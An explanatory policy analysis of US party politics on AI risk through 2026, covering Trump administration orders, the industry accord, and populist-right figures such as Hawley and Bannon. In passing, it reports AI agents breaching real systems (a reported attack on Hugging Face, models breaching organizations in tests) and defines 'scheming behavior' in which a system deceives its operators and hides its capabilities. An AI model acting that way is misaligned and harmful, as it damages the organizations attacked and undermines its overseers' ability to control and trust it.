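# Which US party is likely to claim AI risk as its own issue

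## What it means for a party to claim AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a subject of national politics in the United States since 2023, when senators questioned the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on the technology. "AI risk" is the loose name for the harms people expect from it. These run from chatbots that hurt children, through lost jobs and higher electricity bills, to the possibility that humans lose control of AI systems altogether. That last worry attaches mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. Several of those companies say they are trying to reach superintelligence, AI that would exceed human abilities in most fields. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence"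 as its name for AI in general, which is something else.)

Voters associate most long-running issues in American politics with one party. Those who care about the environment tend to look to Democrats, and those who care about defence have tended to look to Republicans. AI was still unclaimed in September 2026, according to *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026), which cites a Navigator Research poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the impact of Big Tech, social media and AI. The five strategists Winsor interviewed are all Democrats, who have a reason to tell their own party that it could claim the issue. The poll figure does not depend on them, but the question covered social media as well as AI.

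### How a party comes to own an issue

Political scientists call this issue ownership. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term in 1983, and John Petrocik gave the best-known definition in 1996. He said a party owns an issue when it has a reputation for handling that problem better than its rivals. Van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, points out that Petrocik conflated competence with commitment. For example, voters in countries with Green parties see the Greens as committed to the environment, but often do not think them especially able to protect it. Voters also tend to call a party competent because they already like it, so polls on competence partly measure party loyalty.

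A party has probably claimed AI risk if voters name it when pollsters ask whom they trust on the issue, and if its leaders keep raising the issue themselves in platforms, bills and advertisements.

Pollsters usually ask voters some version of "which party do you trust to do a better job handling" an issue. In *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, the political scientists Green and Jennings pooled 10,920 such survey items from five countries and found that parties' reputations on issues change. The Democrats' best-rated issue was welfare and housing until about 2000 and the environment afterwards, and the Republicans' high rating on defence had fallen considerably by 2010. Van der Brug cites other work suggesting that issue ownership is more stable in America's two-party system than elsewhere. A party that came to own AI could probably expect to keep it for some years, but not permanently.

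On some issues, such as crime, everyone wants the same thing and parties compete over who is better at getting it, while on others they disagree about what to do. Van der Brug argues that the line between the two depends on how concretely you ask the question. Everyone wants a clean environment, but people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for it. Similarly, nearly everyone wants humans to stay in control of AI, but people disagree about whether to stop building more capable models. A party could win the public's trust on the shared goal without taking a position on the disputed policy.

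### Four demands under one word

People who want politicians to "do something about AI" may be asking for any of four things.

The mildest is protecting children and jobs. Laws that do this govern how people and employers use AI products but don't regulate the training of new models. In March 2026 the White House itself asked Congress for such a law, in a legislative framework that covered children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On jobs, the 2024 Democratic platform promised to give workers a voice in how their workplaces use AI, according to Miller and Iyer's *US Election* (2024).

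A data-center moratorium is a temporary ban on building or approving the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. People often want one for local reasons, such as electric bills. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026, voters in 10 states went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data-center measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The count covers data-center measures in general, so it indicates the mood behind moratoria rather than how many there were. A moratorium could slow frontier AI, since training needs computing power, but a town that turns a data center away doesn't stop the company from building it in another state.

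Frontier safety rules impose duties on the companies that build the most capable models. The Associated Press reported that in December 2026 the leading proposals in Congress included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for use in a breach. The switch would shut down a particular system that had gone wrong, but the company could go on training the next one. None of these proposals would halt development at a company that met its duties.

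A halt is a legally enforced stop to training more capable frontier AI, either for a time (a pause) or permanently (a ban on superintelligence). The best-known demand for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement's website listed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

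The call to ban superintelligence drew political figures from both sides, though reporters led with the celebrities, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck joined from the right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, joined from the Democratic side. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. The range is unusual, but these are former officials, broadcasters and clergy. No sitting party leader was among the names the institute put forward, so the call committed neither party to anything.

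It is debatable how much the signatories agreed to. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text has no date, no enforcer and no test for when a model has come too close to superintelligence, so someone could sign it and still oppose a pause starting next month. Other campaigners have made more explicit demands. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development.

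### Why anyone asks for a halt

The basic fear is that people will lose control of AI. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data and then test how it behaves. They do not write its behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what it will do in a new situation. Nat Purser, of a research institute that wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, it is getting harder to oversee them and to understand why they do what they do. The Statement's organisers list possible harms ranging from people losing their economic usefulness to human extinction.

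Two developments have made the fear more concrete. AI systems now write code at the companies that build them, so they help make their own successors. If that continues, each generation could arrive faster than the last, with people checking a smaller share of the work. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also broke into real computers. OpenAI reported in August that a swarm of its agents had likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

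The people building AI share some of this fear. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Supporters of a halt see that as a reason not to leave the matter to companies. President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and an engine of the American stock market, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Some people between these positions accept the danger but think safety rules can contain it.

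### The parties in 2023 and 2024

AI risk did not split neatly by party at first. On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican, questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists six Democrats and three Republicans as present. Altman discussed an agency that would license AI programs. Three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and one Republican, Lindsey Graham, backed a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field. Hawley's office presented that hearing as the joint work of Hawley and Blumenthal in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

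Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the parties something to disagree about. It required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government. It also told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring firms that rent out computing power to report foreign customers who trained very large models, provisionally defined as those using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations on a single very large cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Biden also ordered studies of whether AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. All of this belongs with frontier safety rules, and nothing in the order stopped a company from training a bigger model.

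Trump promised at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel the order on his first day back in office and, in the same sentence, to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) wrote the repeal into its platform the following July, calling the order "dangerous" and promising AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". So the danger Republicans saw in AI in 2024 was censorship.

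The Democrats' platform covered AI in far more detail, with funding for the government's AI Safety Institute, a ban on voice impersonations, and measures against algorithmic discrimination. Miller and Iyer still judged that AI wasn't a major priority for the party, and Kamala Harris promised in her convention speech that America, not China, would win the competition in AI and space. A YouGov poll that July found that majorities of both Democrats (72%) and Republicans (52%) favoured more AI regulation. AI was not yet a top concern for voters, according to Fortune (2024). Neither party had claimed the issue by either sign. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and replaced it with the AI Action Plan that summer.

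### Leaders, factions, voters and donors

Four facts about a party go a long way towards settling whether it will claim AI risk, and in which form.

One factor is who leads the party. Trump's promise in Iowa entered the Republican platform after seven months and became government policy after thirteen, an unusually clear example of a leader setting his party's position. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but they will have nobody with that power until they choose a presidential nominee for 2028.

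What it means for a party to claim AI risk also depends on what its factions think the danger is. Gage counts six factions in AI politics, and two of them disagree about whether one party should own the issue. The group she calls AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, wants binding rules on frontier companies, and wants both parties to own the issue. The group she calls AI Populists wants the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. The AI Populists also think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, so they have less reason to want AI halted than to want it under different owners.

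What voters want is a separate question from whether they care enough to vote on it. The 2024 poll only partly answers the first question. Support for "more regulation" is compatible with any of the four demands and is weak evidence that voters want a halt.

The last element is money. AI-focused super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by Gage's figures. The industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to a network that opposes state regulation, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that favours safety rules. A company that trains frontier models could plausibly fund a campaign for audits, but it seems less likely to fund one for a law that would shut down its own training runs.

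## The Trump administration's position and its hold on Republicans

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order at once, but his administration took much longer to settle on a policy. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the White House published an action plan, recommendations to Congress, several executive orders and an agreement with six AI companies. These documents are more mixed than Trump's remarks about AI. They provide for a fair amount of safety research and security testing, but none requires a company to do anything before it trains a more capable model.

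### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23, 2025, has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in diplomacy and security abroad. The plan is based on the premise that the United States is in an AI race. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning it "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) release.

This meant fewer rules for AI companies. Officials were to find and repeal federal regulations that slowed AI down, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had opened under Biden. Companies building data centers would get access to federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews.

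The administration was more cautious about limiting state AI laws than it later became. It wanted to withhold federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws, but it also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

Much of the administration's China policy restricts China's access to technology. It wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and of components for the machines that make them. It suggested using location features in the chips to check that they had not ended up in hostile countries. It also wanted to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and to oppose Chinese influence in international bodies that write AI standards.

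Safety advocates could welcome several of the other proposals. The administration conceded that the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research program on understanding what happens inside models (interpretability), controlling AI systems, and making them robust against attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

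The plan's one firm safety requirement is that federally funded laboratories get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on the laboratories' assurances. The administration was willing to impose rules on biologists to prevent AI-assisted pathogens, but it left cooperation voluntary for AI developers.

### Taking AI law away from the states

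The administration's allies in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, first in the budget bill and then in the annual defence bill, and failed both times. Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one puts pressure on states instead.

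Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous ones, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules.

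The order's main example of a bad law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against the law, according to Pillsbury. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, expected the order to face legal hurdles and thought its full effect was uncertain.

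The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 is mostly mild, but two provisions bear directly on frontier AI (White House, 2026). The first is that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. The second is that Congress should not create any new federal body to regulate AI. If Congress adopted both, no state could pass a frontier safety rule, and no specialised federal agency would exist to write one.

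The framework would leave states their zoning powers, so a town could still refuse a data center. States could also keep enforcing general laws against fraud and child abuse. The administration therefore accepts some of the mildest demands people make about AI, but it would not let states regulate how companies build the models.

### A voluntary system for frontier models

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but called it off, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His decision reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, the investor who had been his AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

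He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The system has three steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
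3. Developers who wish to take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order also rules out a stricter reading, stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Altman had discussed licensing with senators in 2023. The order is narrow, since the test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

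After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering AI controls. He said "We're looking at controls" but that he did not want the country to "come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). This was about as open to regulation as he sounded all year.

### The hoax posts and the accord

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Two days later, Trump responded in a series of posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. The Associated Press reported all of this in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026),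 carried by ABC News.

Trump accepts some government control of AI companies but rejects a standing law that would bind them and limit his own discretion. He said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, and boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

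On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

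The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A Republican could therefore vote for mandatory audits and cite the president's signature. Citing the accord in support of a halt would be much harder, because every step in it assumes that training continues.

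The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, presents the old name as too modest for what the technology can now do. It keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so a chatbot that answers passport questions counts as Super Intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The renaming may make a ban on superintelligence, in the older sense, harder to explain to the public, since it now sounds like a ban on all AI.

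### How a president binds his party

Trump's most dependable tool is the veto. Congress can override one only with two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes). The new Democratic majorities fall well short of that, so until January 2029 a halt that Trump opposes would need the support of dozens of House Republicans and probably more than a dozen Republican senators. A Republican who supports a bill that cannot survive a veto angers the president without changing the law, so most have little reason to do so. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press after the midterms that Democrats might do well to align their own proposals with Trump's March framework.

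Control of the agenda matters as much while the president's party runs Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely decides which bills reach the House floor, said on September 15, 2026 that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but was unsure it would make progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI bill to get a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, three days after the head of a leading AI company had called for a slowdown. Control of the agenda passes to the Democrats in January 2027.

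Primary elections give the president a hold over individual members of Congress. Few people vote in them, and those who do are mostly loyal partisans, so a Trump endorsement of a challenger can end a career. In June 2025 Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed Trump's budget bill, Trump threatened to back a rival, and Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again. Having no primary to face probably made Tillis more willing to dispute the word "hoax" in September 2026, as some other Republicans also did. He still wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself, with Congress perhaps writing some of the results into law.

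Trump also influences voters who have not thought much about AI. Few people have settled views on whether a model might escape human control, and many will go along with a politician they already trust. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking those fears. A Republican who then says AI could be dangerous risks sounding like a Democrat.

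Other leaders adjusted quickly. Johnson told reporters that by "hoax" Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That claim is much weaker than the one Trump posted, and it let Johnson avoid contradicting him. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* notes that Vice President JD Vance, a possible successor to Trump, has also rejected tighter government controls.

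Trump could also hurt Republicans by calling worry about AI a Democratic habit, because voters who do worry may believe him and turn to the Democrats. He can make AI risk a partisan issue, but he has less control over which party benefits.

### Republicans who defied the White House

The best evidence against Trump's hold on Republicans is the Senate's vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a clause from the budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The vote was 99 to 1, according to ynet (2026), an Israeli news site citing Politico. Only Tillis voted to keep the clause. Technology companies had used their influence in the administration to promote it that May. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary.

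But the senators were defying Trump less than one might infer from the number. He wanted the budget bill on his desk by July 4, and the clause had become an obstacle after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backed out of a compromise on it. Ted Cruz, the clause's chief sponsor, voted to drop it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, so Republicans gave Trump what he most wanted. It is also easier to remove a clause than to pass a law. The vote is good evidence that Republicans will protect their states' right to regulate AI, but little evidence of whether they would vote for a halt that a president was fighting.

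Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, argued in December 2025 that an executive order could not override state legislation, and he proposed an AI "bill of rights" and limits on data centers. Florida's Senate passed a version of the AI bill early in 2026, but the state House did not take it up in the regular session. The House's Republican speaker preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government. Term limits barred DeSantis from running for governor again, which made his argument less politically risky.

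Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House and a former Google employee, sponsored a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and would have protected whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators in a memo that the bill was unfixable and that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill died that session. The White House had no vote or veto in Utah, so the bill's defeat is perhaps the clearest sign of how far Trump's influence reaches.

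Neither man asked for a halt, and most of the Republicans in Congress who have broken with Trump also want tests or safety rules. Josh Hawley, for example, has a bill with Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In December 2026 the Associated Press reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats on proposals to slow AI development, but their party's leaders had not.

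### The argument from China, and the replies

The strongest part of Trump and his allies' argument concerns China. Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The argument is that if the United States stops training frontier models and China does not, dangerous systems will still arrive, only later and under a government that Americans can't vote out. The risk to humanity would be no smaller, and the United States would have less say over it.

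A lead could also make the country safer by giving it time to prepare defences. The administration's planners argue that dangers in American models will probably appear in rivals' models later, so whoever is ahead finds out about them first. A halt would give up that warning time, and someone who is very worried about AI could oppose a halt for that reason.

How much room the United States has to slow AI development depends largely on the size of its lead over China. Trump said in July that the country was ahead "by a lot". If so, it could slow down for some months without falling behind, and a lead does little for safety if the country can never use it to be more cautious. This argument is weaker for a permanent ban, which would eventually use up any lead. Trump also said that China has virtually no controls on AI, but ynet describes close central supervision of algorithms and content there,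 along with a strong push to develop the technology. Those controls protect the Communist Party, so they don't show that Beijing would stop a dangerous training run, but they suggest that it could.

The obvious alternative to racing is an agreement. Altman, whose company is among those racing, said in September that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that the industry needed the government's help with international coordination. On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's leaders are therefore at least willing to discuss AI dangers with Trump's government, which makes it harder to argue that no agreement is possible.

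The talks are still far from a halt that each side could verify. Inspectors would need to know where the big clusters of chips are and what they are being used for, and neither government has agreed to that. The location features that the administration proposed for catching smugglers might help with part of this, though nobody in the administration has suggested using them that way. Trump seems to have little interest in a deal. Four days after announcing the dialogue, he said the race would have one winner and one loser, and that there was no need to work with Beijing while America was clearly ahead, according to ETV Bharat's *'AI కాదు- ఇకపై SI'* (2026).

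Trump counts on AI to expand the economy (Fortune, 2026), and he can point to data centers, chip factories and power plants as visible results. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, the mere prospect of a slower build-out pushed stocks down. A legal halt would presumably do much more damage, and voters would blame whoever passed it. Amodei argues that an accident would cost more. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast from someone who sells AI and would lose money from a slowdown, and it is hard to weigh against a fall in share prices that has already happened.

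Trump's allies also distrust the people asking for rules. A licensing system might protect big companies from competition, because start-ups can't afford the lawyers and auditors that big companies can. Sacks describes AI alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump has asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them. His question doesn't fit well with the complaint about licensing, since rules that ruin the leading companies can't also protect them from competition.

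Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the charitable movement that funded much early AI safety work, told Fortune (2025) that the network Sacks describes is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks suggests. Adelstein added that most people's fears about AI are not the ones billionaires talk about.

The worry that incumbents will write the rules is still reasonable, and legislators can address it. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would impose safety duties only on large frontier developers, though it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Under the accord Trump signed, by contrast, five of the largest AI developers and the company that sells them most of their chips will decide together what counts as safe.

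## The populist right's case against AI companies

Some of Trump's supporters think he has sided with the wrong people on AI. They belong to the populist right, the Republicans and conservative activists who oppose large technology companies in the name of workers, families and faith. Its best-known voices on AI are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Both attack AI companies about as harshly as any Democrat, but most of what they ask for would let those companies keep training more capable models.

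### From human dignity to regulation

The populist argument goes roughly like this:

1. God gave human beings a dignity that machines do not have, so machines should not take people's place as workers, friends or moral judges.
2. Large technology companies are hostile to families, workers and conservatives, and will not restrain themselves.
3. Therefore the government may restrain them.

The idea of dignity comes from religious teaching. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). Hawley is the sharpest critic of the companies. He said AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is helping to "install a rich and powerful elite" (quoted in Toscano and Stone, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, 2026).

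Distrust of AI companies is a reason to regulate their behavior, for example by making them pay when a chatbot harms a child, taking away their tax breaks, and stopping them from passing their electricity costs on to households. It is a poor reason to halt AI development, since a change of owners would resolve the complaint.

The argument from human dignity applies most directly to chatbots that pose as children's friends. But it is also a reason to oppose superintelligence, whoever builds it, since a machine that outdid people in most fields would presumably replace them in those fields. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a powerful AI under firm human control was a good tool to have.

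Job losses could also justify a halt in principle, because more capable models can do more people's work, but populists usually ask for less. Toscano and Stone, for instance, asked voters about a law that would require employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

The case for a halt also requires the claim that people may lose control of the next few generations of models and that testing will not catch the problem in time. Whether this is true has nothing to do with faith or the politics of Silicon Valley. Some populists take it seriously, and Hawley has written it into a bill.

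### Hawley's bill to test frontier models

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers any AI system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program that every developer of such a system would have to join. On request, developers would hand over the system's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model. Nobody could release a system without complying, and anyone who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

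The testers would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Hawley and Blumenthal's definition includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people running it, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition therefore covers both the populist complaint about companies and researchers' fears about AI systems.

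The bill would not let officials, including the energy secretary, block a model's release because it was dangerous. Testers would give the company a formal report on the risks they had found and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill sets no passing score, so a company that handed over everything it was asked for could release its model the day after a terrible report. A company that refused to cooperate could not legally release its model and would pay the daily fine, but the bill does not order it to stop training.

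The bill's ban on release also has a gap, because "deploy" means giving outsiders access and a company can do a lot of damage before that. Anthropic's models breached three organizations in tests that did not depend on any release.

The more radical provisions would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing and proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. A halt would need something like both, because someone must be able to refuse permission and to find out who is training what. The department would also draw up options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Using any of these options would require another law, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

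Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist security blog, points out that the bill would give the Energy Department no power to regulate developers. The post still calls the compulsory disclosure a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, and it is hard to see how the department would test the world's most capable models without any.

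Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote almost a year later. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to the country's computer systems, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Speaker Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election.

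The letter was a break with the White House, because Trump's June order lets developers choose whether to submit models for testing and Hawley would require it. It was still a demand for frontier safety rules, and rather light ones, since developers would only have to take part and disclose.

### Electricity bills and a moratorium

Hawley's other work with Blumenthal deals with narrower harms. In October 2025 they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In February 2026 they introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act. It would require data centers to have their own power sources, so that households do not pay for the extra demand, and to disclose their current and expected electricity use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley wanted to write into law Trump's own pledge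 that data centers would not raise electricity bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

His position on data centers hardened during the year. Asked about a moratorium in March, he talked about guarantees on electricity bills and water. Without them, he said, "local residents are gonna start saying no to all of these data centers" (St. Joseph Post, *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium*, 2026). Asked later whether he saw any momentum in Congress, he answered "Only with voters" (News From The States, 2026). In September he introduced a bill to deny large technology companies special tax breaks when they build in low-income areas.

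After Republicans lost the midterms, Hawley posted a list on November 11 of things for Senate Republicans to do in their last six weeks in the majority. "MORATORIUM on data centers" was second, after defunding Planned Parenthood. He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026).

Hawley's spokesperson said the moratorium would last "until Congress passes a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, a page that collects coverage of the senator. A national ban on new data centers would slow frontier AI while it lasted, since companies could not avoid it by building in another state. But they could keep training in their existing data centers, and Congress could end the moratorium with a law about electricity prices that did nothing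 about AI safety. Hawley proposed the halt to lower electricity bills, and any delay to frontier training would be a side effect.

Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, agreed with Hawley that AI companies should not leave ordinary customers with the costs. But he thought a nationwide moratorium was a "blunt and economically costly" way to prevent that, and that developers should instead pay for the power generation and transmission they need. If they did, Hawley's stated reason for a moratorium would no longer apply.

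Hawley's investigation of OpenAI comes closer to the fear of losing control of AI. He opened it after the July attack on Hugging Face, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, and at a hearing he asked "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful with ordinary harms, but it does much less to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, which is the kind that people who want a halt have in mind. Hawley will also lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees, so a Democrat will have to take the investigation's findings further.

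### What Bannon wants to stop

Bannon holds no office, but he has an audience among Trump's most committed supporters. In spring 2026 he said that for populist conservatives AI was "right next to immigration, our top issue", according to Semafor's *MAGA commentator Steve Bannon predicts Republicans will hold the US House*. At the time he asked only for "some modicum of regulatory control" over a technology that he said would hurt children and take away jobs.

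By September Bannon wanted a slowdown to give the government time to regulate. NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) describes his position as regulation without a halt to American AI development. He called for immediate executive action while Congress worked on longer-term legislation, and for a regulator that might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created that commission in 1946 and gave it control of the country's nuclear materials, and private companies later needed its licence to run a reactor. A regulator with that much power over AI could presumably stop a company from training a model, which the Energy Department could not do under Hawley's bill.

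Bannon also told NPR that AI "has some real upsides". This seems a little inconsistent with his signature on the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. He may see no conflict, since the Statement concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. If so, his signature is weak evidence that he would support stopping current training runs.

Bannon does want to stop China's AI. "I want to shut it down," he said, by cutting China off from American technology. He would bar exchanges of chips and knowledge, remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, stop training Chinese students in technology, and expel Chinese-owned companies. He argued that America could then "take our time" over regulation, because there would be no rival to catch up.

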